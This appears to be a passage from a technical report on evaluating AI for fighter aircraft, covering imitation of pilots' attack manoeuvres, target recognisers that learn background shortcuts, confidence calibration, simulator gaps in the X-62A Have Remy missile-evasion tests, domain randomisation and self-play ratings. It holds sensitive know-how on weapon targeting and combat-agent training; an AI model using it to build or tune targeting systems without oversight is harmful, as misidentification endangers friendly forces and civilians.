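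The data include no real flights, so they cannot show the effect of real sensor errors, control delays or g-forces on the pilot. All the published scores measure how well a network predicts the pilot's next command while the pilot is flying, not whether the network could complete the attack. Dantas and colleagues list more pilots, more manoeuvres and validation against flight data as future work.

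### Copying a cue instead of a reason

A network can also predict the pilot's action from the wrong cue. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the standard example. A network learns to drive from images that include the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. It learns to brake when the light is on, which works on the recordings because the two occur together. On the road, the light comes on only when the network brakes, so a network that relies on the light never starts braking. Masking the dashboard gives the network less information but improves its driving, because it then has to rely on the reasons for braking, such as a pedestrian ahead.

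This mistake is called causal confusion. It can occur without a dashboard light when the inputs reveal what the expert has just done. De Haan and colleagues cite an experiment in a realistic driving game in which only one of two policies received the car's recent path. That policy made better predictions on recordings withheld from training. But when it drove, it went little more than half as far as the other policy and had about twice as many collisions, though the collision counts varied widely.

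The pop-up attack data also includes inputs that can reveal the pilot's last command. An aircraft's roll rate depends largely on where the stick was a moment earlier, and pilots usually hold the stick in place for longer than that. A network could therefore score well by continuing whatever roll is already under way. The drop in R² after velocities and accelerations were removed fits two explanations equally well. The networks may have needed these inputs to fly the manoeuvre, or they may have used them to infer the pilot's last command. Prediction scores cannot settle which is true. A network that relied on the last command would have trouble starting a roll by itself.

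More data may not fix this. Park and Levine (2026), in *Behavioral Cloning Mystery*, trained simulated robot arms on unlimited new demonstrations from a program written to move somewhat like a person. Policies that received recent history matched the demonstrations more closely but performed worse at the task. The cause is not settled. These policies may have copied the previous action, or they may have had more inputs that could be unfamiliar.

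In another test, Park and Levine changed only the scale of some inputs, which left the information the same. The training scores were almost the same, but success at the task differed substantially. Success also kept rising long after the error on withheld data had begun to worsen. Early stopping, a common technique that Dantas and colleagues also used, ends training when that error no longer improves, so it could stop training too soon. The robot results come from a different type of network, so they do not show that this happened to the pop-up networks, but they are a reason to save several versions from one training run and test each by having it fly.

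De Haan and colleagues proposed training one network to work with any subset of its inputs, then searching for the right subset. They searched either by asking the expert about situations where versions of the network using different inputs disagreed most, or by letting the versions act and comparing their rewards. Seven inputs have 128 subsets and 16 have 65,536, so the search has to be selective. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) notes that each known form of the problem has needed its own fix, apart from DAgger, which is more general but expensive. Researchers dispute whether this is a separate problem or a case of distribution shift, the difference between the situations in training and those in use. The same tests expose it either way, so the evaluator doesn't need to settle the question.

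### Checking the recordings

An evaluator should first find out who flew, because demonstrations do not always come from pilots. In a Norwegian defence research project, Gorton, Asprusten and Bråthen (2023), in *Imitation learning for modelling air combat behaviour*, created the demonstrations by writing scripts for simulated aircraft. They state this openly, and it was reasonable for a first trial of a method in three simple one-against-one scenarios. But someone who later received only the data files could easily mistake them for recordings of fighter pilots. Each recording should therefore list the pilot's code, experience on the aircraft type and instructions, along with the simulator or aircraft used.

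The code is also useful when several pilots contribute. If one pilot breaks left around a threat and another breaks right, a network trained to minimise the average error may average the two turns and fly straight at the threat. More recordings from the same two pilots would not remove this fault. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning in robots, treats it as separate from poor fit and drift.

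The list of operating conditions shows which situations are missing from the demonstrations, but the evaluator also has to check whether the pilots' mistakes are missing. Developers often discard failed attempts, and they may cut flights to a convenient length. Dantas trimmed every pop-up attack to the length of the shortest. This can do harm if the lost frames come from the end of the longer flights, where the pilot may be pulling out of the dive. The evaluator should ask to see the discarded flights and the uncut versions.

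Pilots can fill the gaps by starting the manoeuvre too high, too slow or off to one side, or by taking over when a partly trained policy gets into difficulty. This provides the range of situations that Simchowitz and colleagues found valuable. The training data should include the recovery but leave out the preceding mistake, or the policy will learn the mistake too.

### Testing the copy

The developers must divide the data into training and test sets by whole flight, because neighbouring frames of a recording are nearly identical. If a program assigned 70% of the frames to training at random, about 91% of the test frames would have an immediate neighbour in the training set, and a network could score well by memorising those neighbours. Dantas and colleagues avoided this by keeping all frames of a recording in the same set. The developers must also train any generator of synthetic flights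 on the training flights alone, since otherwise its output can contain traces of the test flights.

If more than one pilot flew the demonstrations, the developers can also divide the recordings by pilot. With four pilots, they can train four times, each time leaving out a different pilot and testing on that pilot's flights. If the policy's predictions are accurate for new flights by the pilots in the training data but poor for the pilot left out, it has learned personal habits along with the manoeuvre. The developers can use the same method to test whether the policy depends on where the flight began, by leaving out one starting point at a time.

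Prediction scores also need a baseline, such as the score of a rule that repeats the pilot's previous command. If the rule scores almost as well as the network, a high R² is weak evidence that the network has learned when to act.

The policy then flies a closed-loop test, in which each of its actions determines the next situation, as in real use. *Physical AI* makes the general point that low imitation error does not guarantee success in such a test, because success depends on whether the demonstrations cover the situations the policy meets. For the pop-up attack, the evaluator would begin from the recorded starting point and then shift the start by growing amounts in altitude, speed and direction. Other runs would add a gust or a wrong command halfway through. The evaluator would record the dive angle, the miss distance, the lowest altitude and the moment the aircraft leaves the range of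 conditions in the recorded flights. If the policy flies well from the original start but fails from a slightly shifted one, the recordings cover too few situations.

The same runs can show whether the policy relies on a false cue. The evaluator replaces one input, such as the recent roll rate, with a plausible value from another flight and keeps the rest of the observation fixed. If the policy changes its command sharply when a pilot would not, it depends too much on that input. A pilot or engineer should first check that the altered situations could occur in a real aircraft, because tests on impossible situations prove little.

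Finally, pilots can review the situations the policy reached and give the action they would have taken. Park and Levine measured error this way, with their demonstration program as the expert, and found that it followed success more closely than error on withheld recordings did. The developers can add the pilots' answers to the training data as the next round of DAgger. The evaluator then needs new starting points and disturbances for the next test, because the policy has trained on the old ones.

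## Checking the data used to recognise targets

A network that copies a pilot can learn to rely on a cue that merely accompanies the right action, and recognition software can do the same with images. If every training picture of one vehicle shows it on the same kind of ground, the software can learn to identify the ground instead of the vehicle. The policy that uses the software's output never receives the image, so it cannot check for this error.

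A recogniser typically gives each type of target it knows a score between 0 and 1, and the scores add up to 1. If the next piece of software keeps only the highest-scoring label, the policy receives the same input whether that label scored 0.51 or 0.99. Designers can pass on the score too, and perhaps allow the agent to fire only when it is above 0.9, but this rule gives little protection if the scores are higher than the recogniser's accuracy justifies.

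Repeated images help less when their errors share a cause. If each image had an independent 25% chance of a wrong label, a majority vote over five images would be wrong about 10% of the time. But an error caused by the background or the viewing angle tends to recur in every image until the background or angle changes. Until then, the vote is wrong about as often as a single image.

### The Air Force test

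In December 2021, Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* described a test of an experimental target recognition program. The account came from Major General Daniel Simpson, the Air Force's assistant deputy chief of staff for intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance. The program first performed well on data from a sensor that viewed a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle. It was then right "maybe about 25 percent of the time" on data from another sensor, which viewed several missiles from almost directly above.

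In Simpson's account, the program was 90% confident in its answers while getting three quarters of them wrong, though people often retell this as a fall in accuracy from 90% to 25%. Simpson found the misplaced confidence more worrying than the low accuracy, and said the cause was that "we fed it the wrong training data".

The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed at once, so the case cannot show which change caused the problem. Defense One explains that such gaps are common in military data because an air force may have many overhead images but very few from other angles, and because photographs of Chinese or Russian missile launchers are much harder to get than photographs of pedestrians.

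### Recognising the ground instead of the vehicle

*The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* found no primary source for the popular story of an army network that seemed to detect tanks but had learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones. Versions differ on whether the network learned the weather, the time of day or how the film was developed. The story probably grew out of a question that the computer scientist Edward Fredkin asked at a conference in the 1960s. The MSTAR dataset is a better example for evaluators because researchers have studied it for more than 20 years.

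MSTAR is a public set of radar images of ten military vehicles, collected in the 1990s. The images come from synthetic aperture radar, which combines echoes received along a flight path into a picture of the ground. A vehicle appears as a cluster of bright points with a dark radar shadow behind it. In the standard test, networks train on images taken at a depression angle (the radar beam's angle below the horizontal) of 17° and classify images taken at 15°. Networks now classify about 99% of the test images correctly.

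In *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, Shaya (2026) removed the vehicle from each 128-by-128-pixel image by setting the central 96 by 96 pixels to zero, which left a frame of ground 16 pixels wide. A network trained and tested on these frames still identified the vehicle correctly 73.3% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. Shaya repeated the experiment on ATRNet-STAR, a newer set of 40 civilian vehicle types in five kinds of scene, and averaged every result over three seeds.

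| Part of the image used in training and testing | MSTAR | ATRNet-STAR, same scenes | ATRNet-STAR, new scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 99.1% | 90.8% | 22.8% |
| Background only | 73.3% | 63.3% | 6.9% |
| Square around the vehicle only | 98.5% | 87.3% | 30.8% |

The background scores come from networks trained on images without vehicles. They show that the ground can reveal the target's class, but not that a network trained on whole images relies on it. Other experiments on MSTAR provide that evidence. Shaya cites one in which researchers blanked out the ground in a trained network's test images, and accuracy fell from 98% to 33%. Part of that drop may have occurred because the network had never been trained on blank ground, but swapping in different real ground also cut accuracy, to between 50% and 60%.

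Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR*, measured how much eight networks relied on the background to recognise vehicles in MSTAR images. They divided each image into vehicle, shadow and background, and calculated each region's Shapley value. This is the average rise in the score for the correct vehicle when the region is revealed, taken over every order in which the three can be revealed. The background supplied between 27% and 50% of the total contribution, depending on the network. The network with the largest background share also had the highest test accuracy, 98.2%, so choosing a network by test accuracy would have selected the one that relied most on the background.

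The result is surprising because all the MSTAR vehicles stood on flat grassland. Li and colleagues found that brightness relative to the ground differed between vehicle types, in nearly the same pattern in the training and test images. When they evened out these differences, the background contributed less, but large networks still used the texture of the ground. Nobody outside the programme can trace the cause further, because the details of how the images were collected are not public.

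These percentages come from radar images of ground vehicles, so they don't measure how often an infrared recogniser would mislabel a fighter. The same mechanism could still affect an infrared recogniser, for instance if most training images of one aircraft type had the same sky behind them.

### Can better training correct the bias?

More varied data did not remove the shortcut of recognising targets by their background. ATRNet-STAR includes city, factory, woodland, sandstone and bare-soil scenes, yet the background alone was enough for 63.3% accuracy, compared with 2.5% for guessing. Part of that accuracy may come from the dataset's standard split, which assigns images to training and testing at random. Two views of the same parked vehicle from neighbouring directions can therefore end up with one in the training set and the other in the test set.

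When Shaya trained on sandstone and bare soil and tested on the other three scenes, accuracy on whole images fell from 96.8% to 22.8%. Removing most of the background raised accuracy by eight points, so the ground had caused some of the errors, but a far larger loss remained. The square left around the vehicle still contained a good deal of ground, since a typical vehicle's bounding box filled less than a third of it. The vehicle's appearance also changes. *ATRNet-STAR* (2025), the paper that introduced the data, shows that buildings and trees can cast radar shadows over a vehicle or add their echoes to its image.

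Training on more radar images did not help either. SARATR-X is a network pretrained on about 180,000 of them, whereas Shaya's main network was pretrained on photographs. SARATR-X matched that network on whole MSTAR images and scored 79.2% on backgrounds alone, about six points higher, but it reached only 16.8% in the new scenes. The benchmark's own tests also produced poor scores, 19.5% and 16.5%, but ranked the two kinds of network in the opposite order, so the ranking depends on how each was trained.

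Jang, Cho and Kim (2025), in *Learning Object-Centric Representations in SAR Images with Multi-Level Feature Fusion*, try to make the network separate vehicle from background without hand-drawn outlines. On one ATRNet-STAR split, the regions their method found overlapped the true ones by an average of 37%, compared with 32% for the best competing method. This improves on a low baseline, but better separation does not guarantee better recognition.

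The strongest correction was tested on ordinary-looking images rather than radar. In *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, Roder and Schweighofer (2026) train a small network to find the object, cut it out, fill the hole and paste the object onto backgrounds from other images. They tested this on computer-generated pictures of four vehicle types, where the pairing of vehicle and surroundings changed between training and testing. Overall accuracy was 37.9% with standard training and 95.3% with background swapping. In the worst combination of vehicle and surroundings, accuracy rose from 9.5% to 87.2%. Several common ways of varying training images, such as blending two pictures together, cut overall accuracy to 11.8%.

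Shaya suggests pasting vehicles onto other backgrounds as a next step for radar. A vehicle pasted into a radar image would lack the shadows and stray echoes of its new surroundings, so the method may well be less effective there. An evaluator should treat any claim that a recogniser has been corrected as unproven until the recogniser has passed a test in a new scene.

### Testing on an absent sensor, place and season

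Before training, developers should group the images by sensor, place, season and collection flight. They should then withhold every image from one place, train on the rest and test on the withheld images. They should repeat this with one sensor withheld, then with one season withheld. Unlike the Air Force test, changing one condition at a time shows which conditions matter. A final test should change several conditions together, because several will change together in deployment. Nobody should use the withheld images to tune the recogniser or to decide when to stop training.

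Viewing angle should be tested separately. Shaya trained each network on 230 images per vehicle type and varied only the depression angles of the images. Networks trained at a single angle scored between 83% and 89% on new images from that angle. Across all the training sets, average accuracy was 57% when the nearest training angle was 15° away, 39% at 30° and 26% at 45°. Spreading the same number of images over more angles did not help, because fewer of them came from the angle nearest the test. The result might differ with far more images.

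Filling only some of the gaps can do harm. In another experiment, Shaya trained the network on images of 30 vehicle types at both 15° and 60°, and of the other ten at 15° only. At 60°, the network correctly identified 9.0% of the images of those ten types, down from 22.4% when it had been trained without any 60° images. It labelled 89.5% of them as one of the other 30 types, apparently because it had learned to associate a steep view with those types. Accuracy on the 30 types was 68.6%, which brought the average over all 40 to about 54%, more than twice the earlier figure. A developer who looked only at the average would have reported a large improvement, even though any friendly vehicle among the ten had become more likely to be misidentified.

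The evaluator therefore needs a table showing the accuracy for each target type in each condition and the incorrect labels the software gave. As a simple safeguard, Shaya suggests comparing the viewing angle with the nearest training angle for each candidate type and referring the image to an analyst if the gap is large. An uncrewed aircraft in a fight may have no analyst available, so the software can pass "unknown" to the policy instead. The policy's training must have included that answer, and the evaluator should check how the policy responds to it.

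### Masking the target

The masking test has two versions, because the background can contain information about the target that a network does not use. To find out whether the information is there, developers blank out the target in every image, train a new network on these images and test it on others blanked in the same way. The blank area should always be the same size, or its outline will reveal the size of the target. If targets are not always centred, developers should also train a network on the position of the blank area alone. On ATRNet-STAR, that network scored 5.2%, so position explained little of the 63.3% scored with the targets blanked out.

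To find out whether the finished recogniser uses the background, the evaluator swaps the backgrounds in the test images but keeps the targets. If many of the recogniser's labels change, it depends on the surroundings. If its labels stay the same, but a separate model trained on the backgrounds alone identifies targets well above the rate of guessing, that would mean the backgrounds contain clues to the target type but this recogniser makes little use of them.

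### Does 90% confidence mean 90% correct?

A recogniser is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. To measure this, the evaluator sorts the test images into groups by the confidence of the answer and compares each group's average confidence with its accuracy. Here is an invented test of 200 images from a place absent from training:

| Confidence | Images | Average confidence | Correct answers | Accuracy | Gap |
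|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–70% | 40 | 60% | 22 | 55% | 5 points |
| 70–90% | 60 | 80% | 36 | 60% | 20 points |
| 90–100% | 100 | 95% | 70 | 70% | 25 points |

The usual summary, which *Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification* (2025) sets out, is the expected calibration error. It averages the gaps, weighting each by its share of the images:

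expected calibration error = (0.2 × 5) + (0.3 × 20) + (0.5 × 25) = 19.5 points

For a policy that accepts labels with confidence above 90%, the bottom row matters more than the average. The policy would accept 100 labels, and 30 would be wrong, although the confidence implied only five errors. With 100 independent images, the 70% accuracy is uncertain by about nine points either way, and by more if many of the images come from the same few flights. In the Air Force test, the gap between confidence and accuracy was about 65 points.

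A recogniser can be well calibrated without being useful. For example, one that always reported 25% confidence and was right 25% of the time would have no calibration error. Because calibration error is an average, it can also be low overall even when confidence and accuracy differ widely for one type of target. The evaluator should therefore repeat the calculation for each type, starting with friendly aircraft.

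Calibration also depends on how common each kind of target is. Suppose a recogniser correctly labels 95% of hostile aircraft as hostile, but also wrongly labels 5% of friendly aircraft as hostile. If half the aircraft in the test are hostile, 95% of its "hostile" labels are correct. If only one in 20 is hostile, as might happen on a patrol in friendly airspace, half of those labels are wrong, even though the recogniser has not changed.

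Researchers are working on methods that keep a model's confidence accurate in new conditions. *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty* (2026) reports lower calibration error than most competing methods on everyday images with increasing amounts of distortion. *Expectation Consistency Loss* (2026) handles changes in the images but excludes cases where the relation between an image and its correct label changes, including the patrol example. The evaluator still has to measure calibration on the withheld sensor, place and season, with a realistic mix of targets.

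### Listing the missing combinations

Tests on withheld data work only for conditions that somebody has collected. To find the missing conditions, evaluators can use a method from Lanus, Freeman and colleagues (2021), who adapted pairwise coverage to compare two data sets by counting the combinations that appear in one but not the other. Comparing the intended area of use with the training data in this way produces a list of the combinations that training left out.

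Their example, which Ahamed, Aggarwal and colleagues detail in *ATTL*, uses small satellite images from California, some of which contain an aircraft. The images came with almost no record of the conditions, so the researchers calculated 12 properties from the pixels, such as average redness and variation in brightness, and divided each into three levels. Pairing each level with "aircraft" or "no aircraft" gives 12 × 3 × 2 = 72 combinations. The southern images contained 60 of these and the northern images 67, including eight that were missing from the south. Only one southern combination was missing from the north.

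A network trained on the south scored 98% there and 92% in the north. A network trained on the north showed no such drop when tested on the south, although the north had about half as many images (10,849 against 21,151). The list of missing combinations therefore correctly indicated which region was the weaker training set, while the number of images suggested the opposite. Still, this is only one pair of regions, and the eight missing combinations of colour and brightness may not have caused the errors.

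Ahamed and colleagues then added northern images to the training data. Accuracy in the north rose to 96.5% with 395 images chosen because they contained missing combinations, each made up of three of the 12 properties plus "aircraft" or "no aircraft". It rose to 94.9% with 395 images chosen at random. The comparison is biased towards the targeted choice, because the researchers removed the added images from the test, which took the unfamiliar combinations out of the test for the targeted choice but left most of them in the test for the random one. Much of the benefit came from having some images of the new place.

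A list's usefulness depends on which conditions it includes. *Combinatorial Testing Applications for Artificial Intelligence Metacognition* (Lanus and Freeman, 2025) summarises a way to find out which ones matter. Developers retrain the network without one combination of conditions, keeping the amount of data the same, and compare results on test images with and without that combination. For aircraft in satellite images, resolution, type of landscape and hour of day affected both how many aircraft the network found and how many of its detections were real, while season affected only how many it found. The satellite's viewing angle affected neither, but the angle was decisive in Shaya's radar images, so each sensor needs its own list.

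### What synthetic images can fill

Once the evaluator knows what the data lacks, developers may propose filling the gaps with computer-generated images. These come with exact labels and can show a target from any angle, in any season and against any background. If the real images all show a target on the same kind of ground, synthetic ones can show it elsewhere. They can also supply many more examples. *RarePlanes* (2021) offers 14,700 hand-labelled aircraft in real satellite scenes and about 630,000 in synthetic ones.

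Simulating a target's radar image requires knowing how the target reflects radar. If nobody knows how a foreign missile launcher reflects radar from above, the simulated reflection is a guess, and 10,000 images of it all repeat that guess. Shaya notes that simulated and measured radar images still differ. Even if synthetic images look realistic, they may not be useful for training, and the same is true of the synthetic flight recordings added to the pop-up attack data.

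Synthetic images can also create a new shortcut. If most images of one type are synthetic and most of another are real, a network can tell the two types apart by traces of the rendering. Developers should therefore mix real and synthetic images in similar proportions for every type. They should avoid adding a new viewing angle only for the vehicles they have good computer models of, since Shaya's experiment with the ten missing types suggests that the network could then recognise the other vehicles less accurately.

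To check whether the synthetic images helped, developers train the recogniser with and without them, using several seeds, and test both versions on real images from the withheld conditions. If no real images exist for a condition, a good score on synthetic ones shows only that the recogniser works on simulated images. The evaluator should keep that condition on the list of gaps, and the software should treat even a confident label in that condition as unconfirmed.

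## Checking the simulator and the simulated opponents

A policy trained by reinforcement learning makes its own training data by flying in a simulator, so there is no set of recordings to inspect. If the simulated aircraft has too little drag, every example contains that error, and longer training does not correct it. If the simulated enemy always breaks left, the policy never practises against one that breaks right. Simulator errors and a narrow set of opponents therefore do the same harm as biased recordings or images.

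Training can also magnify an error. If an error makes a manoeuvre look better than it is, the policy earns extra reward for it and tends to fly it more often. An error that makes a good manoeuvre look bad in the simulator is harder to notice, because the policy stops flying the manoeuvre and the finished behaviour gives no sign that anything is missing.

Dantas and colleagues point out that an agent keeps more of its learned skill in a real aircraft if the simulator modelled the airframe, sensors and weapons realistically. No simulator is exact, so the evaluator has to find out which of the simulator's errors the policy depends on.

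### Four gaps between simulator and aircraft

The first gap is in the aerodynamics. Suppose the simulator understates how much speed the aircraft loses in a hard turn. The policy learns to turn hard at once, because in training it always had enough speed left for a second turn. In the real aircraft, the second turn is too slow. Small errors can matter a good deal. When Quinones-Grueiro and Biswas moved a learned controller for an eight-rotor drone from simulation to the real world, its deviation in flight increased by about 100%. After the X-62A's first flights under AI control in 2022, DARPA's programme manager reported no major issues but "some differences compared to simulation-based results", without giving figures.

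A simulator can also differ from the real aircraft in how quickly it responds to commands. In *AgilePE*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained two small quadcopters in simulation, one to keep its opponent in view and the other to escape. On the real drones, thrust responded about 45 milliseconds after a command, but the policy issued a new command every 16 milliseconds, so nearly three commands went out before the first took effect. A policy trained without that delay would command more thrust before the drone had responded to the first command, and the drone would overshoot. Tang and colleagues therefore built the delay into their simulator.

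Simulators often leave out sensor errors too. Gregory Search, an Air Force test pilot, lists some that would occur in real combat in his 2025 paper *Training Environment for High Performance Aircraft Reinforcement Learning*. Warning receivers report threats that are not there, radar can give an ambiguous range or speed, and infrared cameras lose a target that hardly stands out from the sky. Without GPS, an aircraft's estimate of its own position can drift by 0.8 nautical miles an hour or more. A policy trained on error-free data may treat every jump in the target's reported position as a manoeuvre, and it has not practised responding when the track disappears.

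The largest gap may be perfect knowledge of the opponent. Search explains that in the X-62A's flights for DARPA, the adversary sent the agent its own state as fewer than 100 numbers, whereas real sensors might deliver megabits per second. A policy trained this way can come to depend on cues that no radar supplies promptly, such as the start of an opponent's roll. It also never has to search for a lost enemy or fly so as to keep the enemy within the sensor's field of view. The X-62A later flew infrared intercepts using a real sensor, 27 in eight flights by Lockheed Martin's count, but an intercept is an easier tracking task than a turning fight.

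### Have Remy

Have Remy, a project of the US Air Force Test Pilot School and Lockheed Martin's Skunk Works, is the most detailed public example of combat agents going from crude simulations into a real fighter. It ran through 2025, and Lockheed Martin disclosed it in February 2026. The name comes from the cartoon rat in *Ratatouille* who controls a cook's movements, according to Defense One's *Air Force test pilots used tactical AI to evade a missile* (2026).

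The agents had to evade an incoming missile. Students at the school defined the scenario and helped shape the training, which used billions of simulated missions, according to Lockheed Martin's *Flying Tactical AI From Classroom to Cockpit* (2026). According to the magazine Aerospace America, Lockheed Martin developed dozens of agents, and engineers put them through simplified simulations with randomised conditions. The best performers moved up to medium-fidelity and then high-fidelity simulations, where students sat in a simulator cockpit and watched the agents perform the manoeuvres planned for the real flights.

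At least five agents later flew the X-62A, in about half a dozen flights over Edwards Air Force Base in autumn 2025. The two-person crew took off manually, chose a scenario and an agent on a tablet, and handed over control. The agent flew until it dodged the missile, was hit or exceeded a safety limit. The crew then took over and either landed or set up the next run. Lockheed Martin counts more than 100 test points.

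The missile was simulated in flight as well as on the ground. The flights could therefore test how the real aircraft responded to the agents' commands, with real air and real delays, but not the missile model or the sensor that would have to warn of a missile. If the simulated missile turned too slowly, an agent could have escaped it over Edwards, as in the simulator, with a manoeuvre that would fail against a real one.

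Captain Young Wu, a fighter pilot on the project, told Aerospace America that the agents mostly flew as expected, such as by rolling the jet upside down and pulling, or by weaving. But a fighter pilot would not recognise some of the manoeuvres as missile evasion. First Lieutenant James Wang, a flight test engineer, called one flight he was on "extremely nauseating". During that flight, an agent turned left by banking right and pushing the nose away, instead of banking left and pulling as a pilot would. The push put negative g on the crew, lifting them in their seats, and the turn ended in a dive.

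The published accounts do not explain the manoeuvre. It may be a good evasion that pilots avoid because negative g is unpleasant and their bodies tolerate little of it. The simplified missile model may have made pushing look as effective as pulling when it is not. Or the reward may have included no penalty for negative g. To separate these explanations, engineers could start from the same moment in a simulator with a more detailed missile model, fly both the push and the conventional turn, and compare the miss distances. Repeating the flight against the original simulated missile would not show which explanation is right.

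Promoting agents through simulations of increasing fidelity has a similar limitation. Although it removes agents that did well only because the crude simulation was wrong, it does not bring back agents that the crude simulation scored too low.

Wang, Wu and Matthew Beard of Lockheed Martin wanted to know whether their method could transfer agents from simulation to real flight, and all three concluded that it had. They stressed that the aim was never to dodge every missile, which was impossible in some scenarios. Lockheed Martin likewise claims "robust sim-to-real transfer".

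The participants may well be right, but outsiders cannot check their claims. Neither the company's statement nor the magazine's account includes the share of missiles evaded in simulation and in flight, the distance between predicted and flown paths, the ranges used for randomisation, or the score an agent needed for promotion. The company says that students gave feedback on algorithms that assess how well an agent's performance in flight matches its performance in simulation. The results from those algorithms would be the best evidence, but they are not public.

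It is also unclear how much the agents changed between flights. The Aviationist could not tell whether the project flew one series of tests or repeatedly flew and retrained the agents. The company's statement describes a "fly-fix-fly" process, with updates sent to the aircraft within hours. If engineers corrected an agent after one flight and then flew it in the same scenario, the second result would be weaker evidence of how the agent handles new scenarios.

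### Domain randomisation and its cost

Have Remy relied on domain randomisation, in which the software varies the simulator's properties at random during training. Wang hoped that the real aircraft would behave like some mixture of the simulated ones. In a common version, the software draws new values at the start of each simulated flight:

value used = measured value × a random number between 1 − p and 1 + p

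With p = 0.2, for instance, drag may be up to 20% higher or lower than measured. The policy usually receives no information about the values the software drew, so training favours commands that work reasonably well across the whole range.

Training on a range of simulated aircraft makes the policy more cautious. Suppose an aircraft needs 2,000 feet to pull out of a dive, and that this height varies inversely with how hard the aircraft can pull. If training includes aircraft that pull 20% less hard, the policy has to allow for 2,500 feet, so it always pulls out the normal aircraft 500 feet higher than necessary. If damage or a heavy load leaves the real aircraft 40% weaker, it needs about 3,300 feet, and a policy that allows only 2,500 still flies it into the ground.

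Ferede, Blaha and colleagues (2025), in *One Net to Rule Them All*, measured both effects with racing drones. They trained networks to fly a small drone round a figure-eight track, using four levels of randomisation, and flew each network three times for 12 seconds. They also repeated every flight in the simulator from the same starting conditions. The reward mainly measures progress along the track. These are averages over the three flights:

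| Randomisation (p) | Reward in simulation | Reward in flight | Gates passed in flight | Average speed in flight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80.9 | 8.1 | 5.7 | 6.5 m/s |
| 10% | 78.0 | 59.7 | 38.7 | 7.1 m/s |
| 20% | 69.7 | 55.6 | 35.3 | 6.5 m/s |
| 30% | 60.6 | 53.6 | 37.0 | 6.4 m/s |

The network with the best score in simulation was by far the worst in the air, where it failed after about six gates. Between 10% and 30%, the simulator's predictions became more accurate, but the drone flew about a tenth slower.

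Randomisation did not help outside its range. Ferede and colleagues also tested the small drone's networks on a simulated larger drone, and every network crashed in at least 99.8% of runs, including the one trained with 30% randomisation. The larger drone was far outside that network's training range. For example, one measure of how strongly a motor pitches the drone was 217 for the small drone, so 30% randomisation reached at most 282, but the large drone's value was 573. A network trained on ranges wide enough for both drones crashed in only 5.4% of simulated runs on the small drone and 1.2% on the large one, but it passed just 31 gates per flight on the real small drone. Any air force that wants to use one policy on different airframes will face the same trade-off between covering more airframes and performing well on each.

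Other experiments give conflicting evidence on whether randomisation is necessary. In *Crazyflow* (2026), a network trained without randomisation followed a set path and stayed stable on a real drone with a low battery, with a propeller guard missing and with about 25% more mass. The extra mass increased its error, but the network still beat a conventional controller. In *How to Model Your Crazyflie Brushless* (2026), a drone also stayed level with little or no randomisation, though it held its height less accurately. Too much randomisation made it fly significantly worse, and the paper recommends 10% to 20%.

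The difference probably comes from the task and from how accurate the simulator was to begin with. A racing drone flies near its motors' limit, so it has little spare power to correct for even a small error in the model. Missile evasion resembles racing in this respect. Search cautions that conclusions from drone simulations would probably not hold for fighters, because their speed and manoeuvrability are so different. The percentages in the table should therefore not guide the choice for a jet, though the trade-off itself is likely to apply.

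Randomisation also covers only what the simulator models. Tang and colleagues, for example, left drag out of their drone model. A random multiplier cannot restore a force that is missing from the equations, so a policy may fail because of that force even if every listed property stays within its range.

### Self-play and the opponent pool

Developers cannot randomise an opponent as simply, because no short list of numbers describes how a pilot fights. Many therefore use self-play, in which the agent trains against current or earlier copies of itself. Its opponents improve as it does, and developers don't have to write them by hand.

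DeMay and colleagues used it to build the most advanced of the laboratory's own agents for the AlphaDogfight Trials. Their training software, the Coliseum, keeps a pool of past agents for the newest agent to fight. The software picks stronger opponents more often than weaker ones, and periodically calculates the newest agent's share of wins. Once that share is high enough, the software adds a copy of the agent to the pool and training continues. DeMay and colleagues wanted opponents that were diverse and close in skill, to keep the agent from specialising too narrowly.

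An agent that trains only against its latest rival, rather than a pool of opponents, can forget how to beat anyone else. *Territory Paint Wars* (2026) shows how developers can miss this. Two agents learned a simple game by playing each other. After 8,000 games, one of them won 73.5% of its games against a player that moved at random. After 12,000 games, it won only 21.6%. Its win rate against its training partner, the developers' usual measure of progress, stayed near 50% throughout the decline.

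Tang and colleagues found a milder form in their drones. They tested the escaping drone against a simple scripted pursuer that took no part in this stage of training. At the start, the pursuer kept it in view 9.5% of the time. This fell to 4.0% early in training and then rose to 12.3% by the end, so the final policy was worse against this opponent than the initial one. When they trained against a pool of past opponents instead, the final figure was about 5% or 6%. But the drones trained without a pool did best on average against other learned opponents.

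An opponent pool made only of an agent's past versions may still be too uniform. In *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Geles, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2026) compared several ways to train racing drones. Four agents that learned together flew almost without collisions, because each had settled on its own line round the track. When each one raced against copies of itself, it completed only about 60% of the race on average. Agents trained against their past versions completed about 80% in four-drone races against mixed opponents. Adding agents trained by other methods to the pool gave the best results.

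In real races with three of these drones and a human champion, the drones completed 92% of the distance on average, and the human 58%. However, training never involved more than four drones, and the drones' average fell to 56% with eight on the track. In the simulated races, some test opponents came from the same training methods as those in the pool, so they were not entirely unfamiliar.

### How a rating can mislead

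The Coliseum ranks its agents by Elo rating, a system devised for chess players. Each agent has a number that rises when it wins and falls when it loses, by more if the result was unexpected. In the usual version, the difference between two ratings gives the expected result:

expected score of A against B = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((B's rating − A's rating) ÷ 400))

An agent rated 200 points above its opponent should score about 76%. The formula assumes that skill is one quantity, so if A is better than B and B is better than C, A must be better than C. In combat, tactics can form a circle. Here is an invented example, with each row showing how often that agent wins:

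| | Against A | Against B | Against C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 80% | 20% |
| B | 20% | – | 80% |
| C | 80% | 20% | – |

If all three fight equally often, each wins half its fights, so their ratings end up equal. Equal ratings predict an even contest for every pair, although every pair is lopsided.

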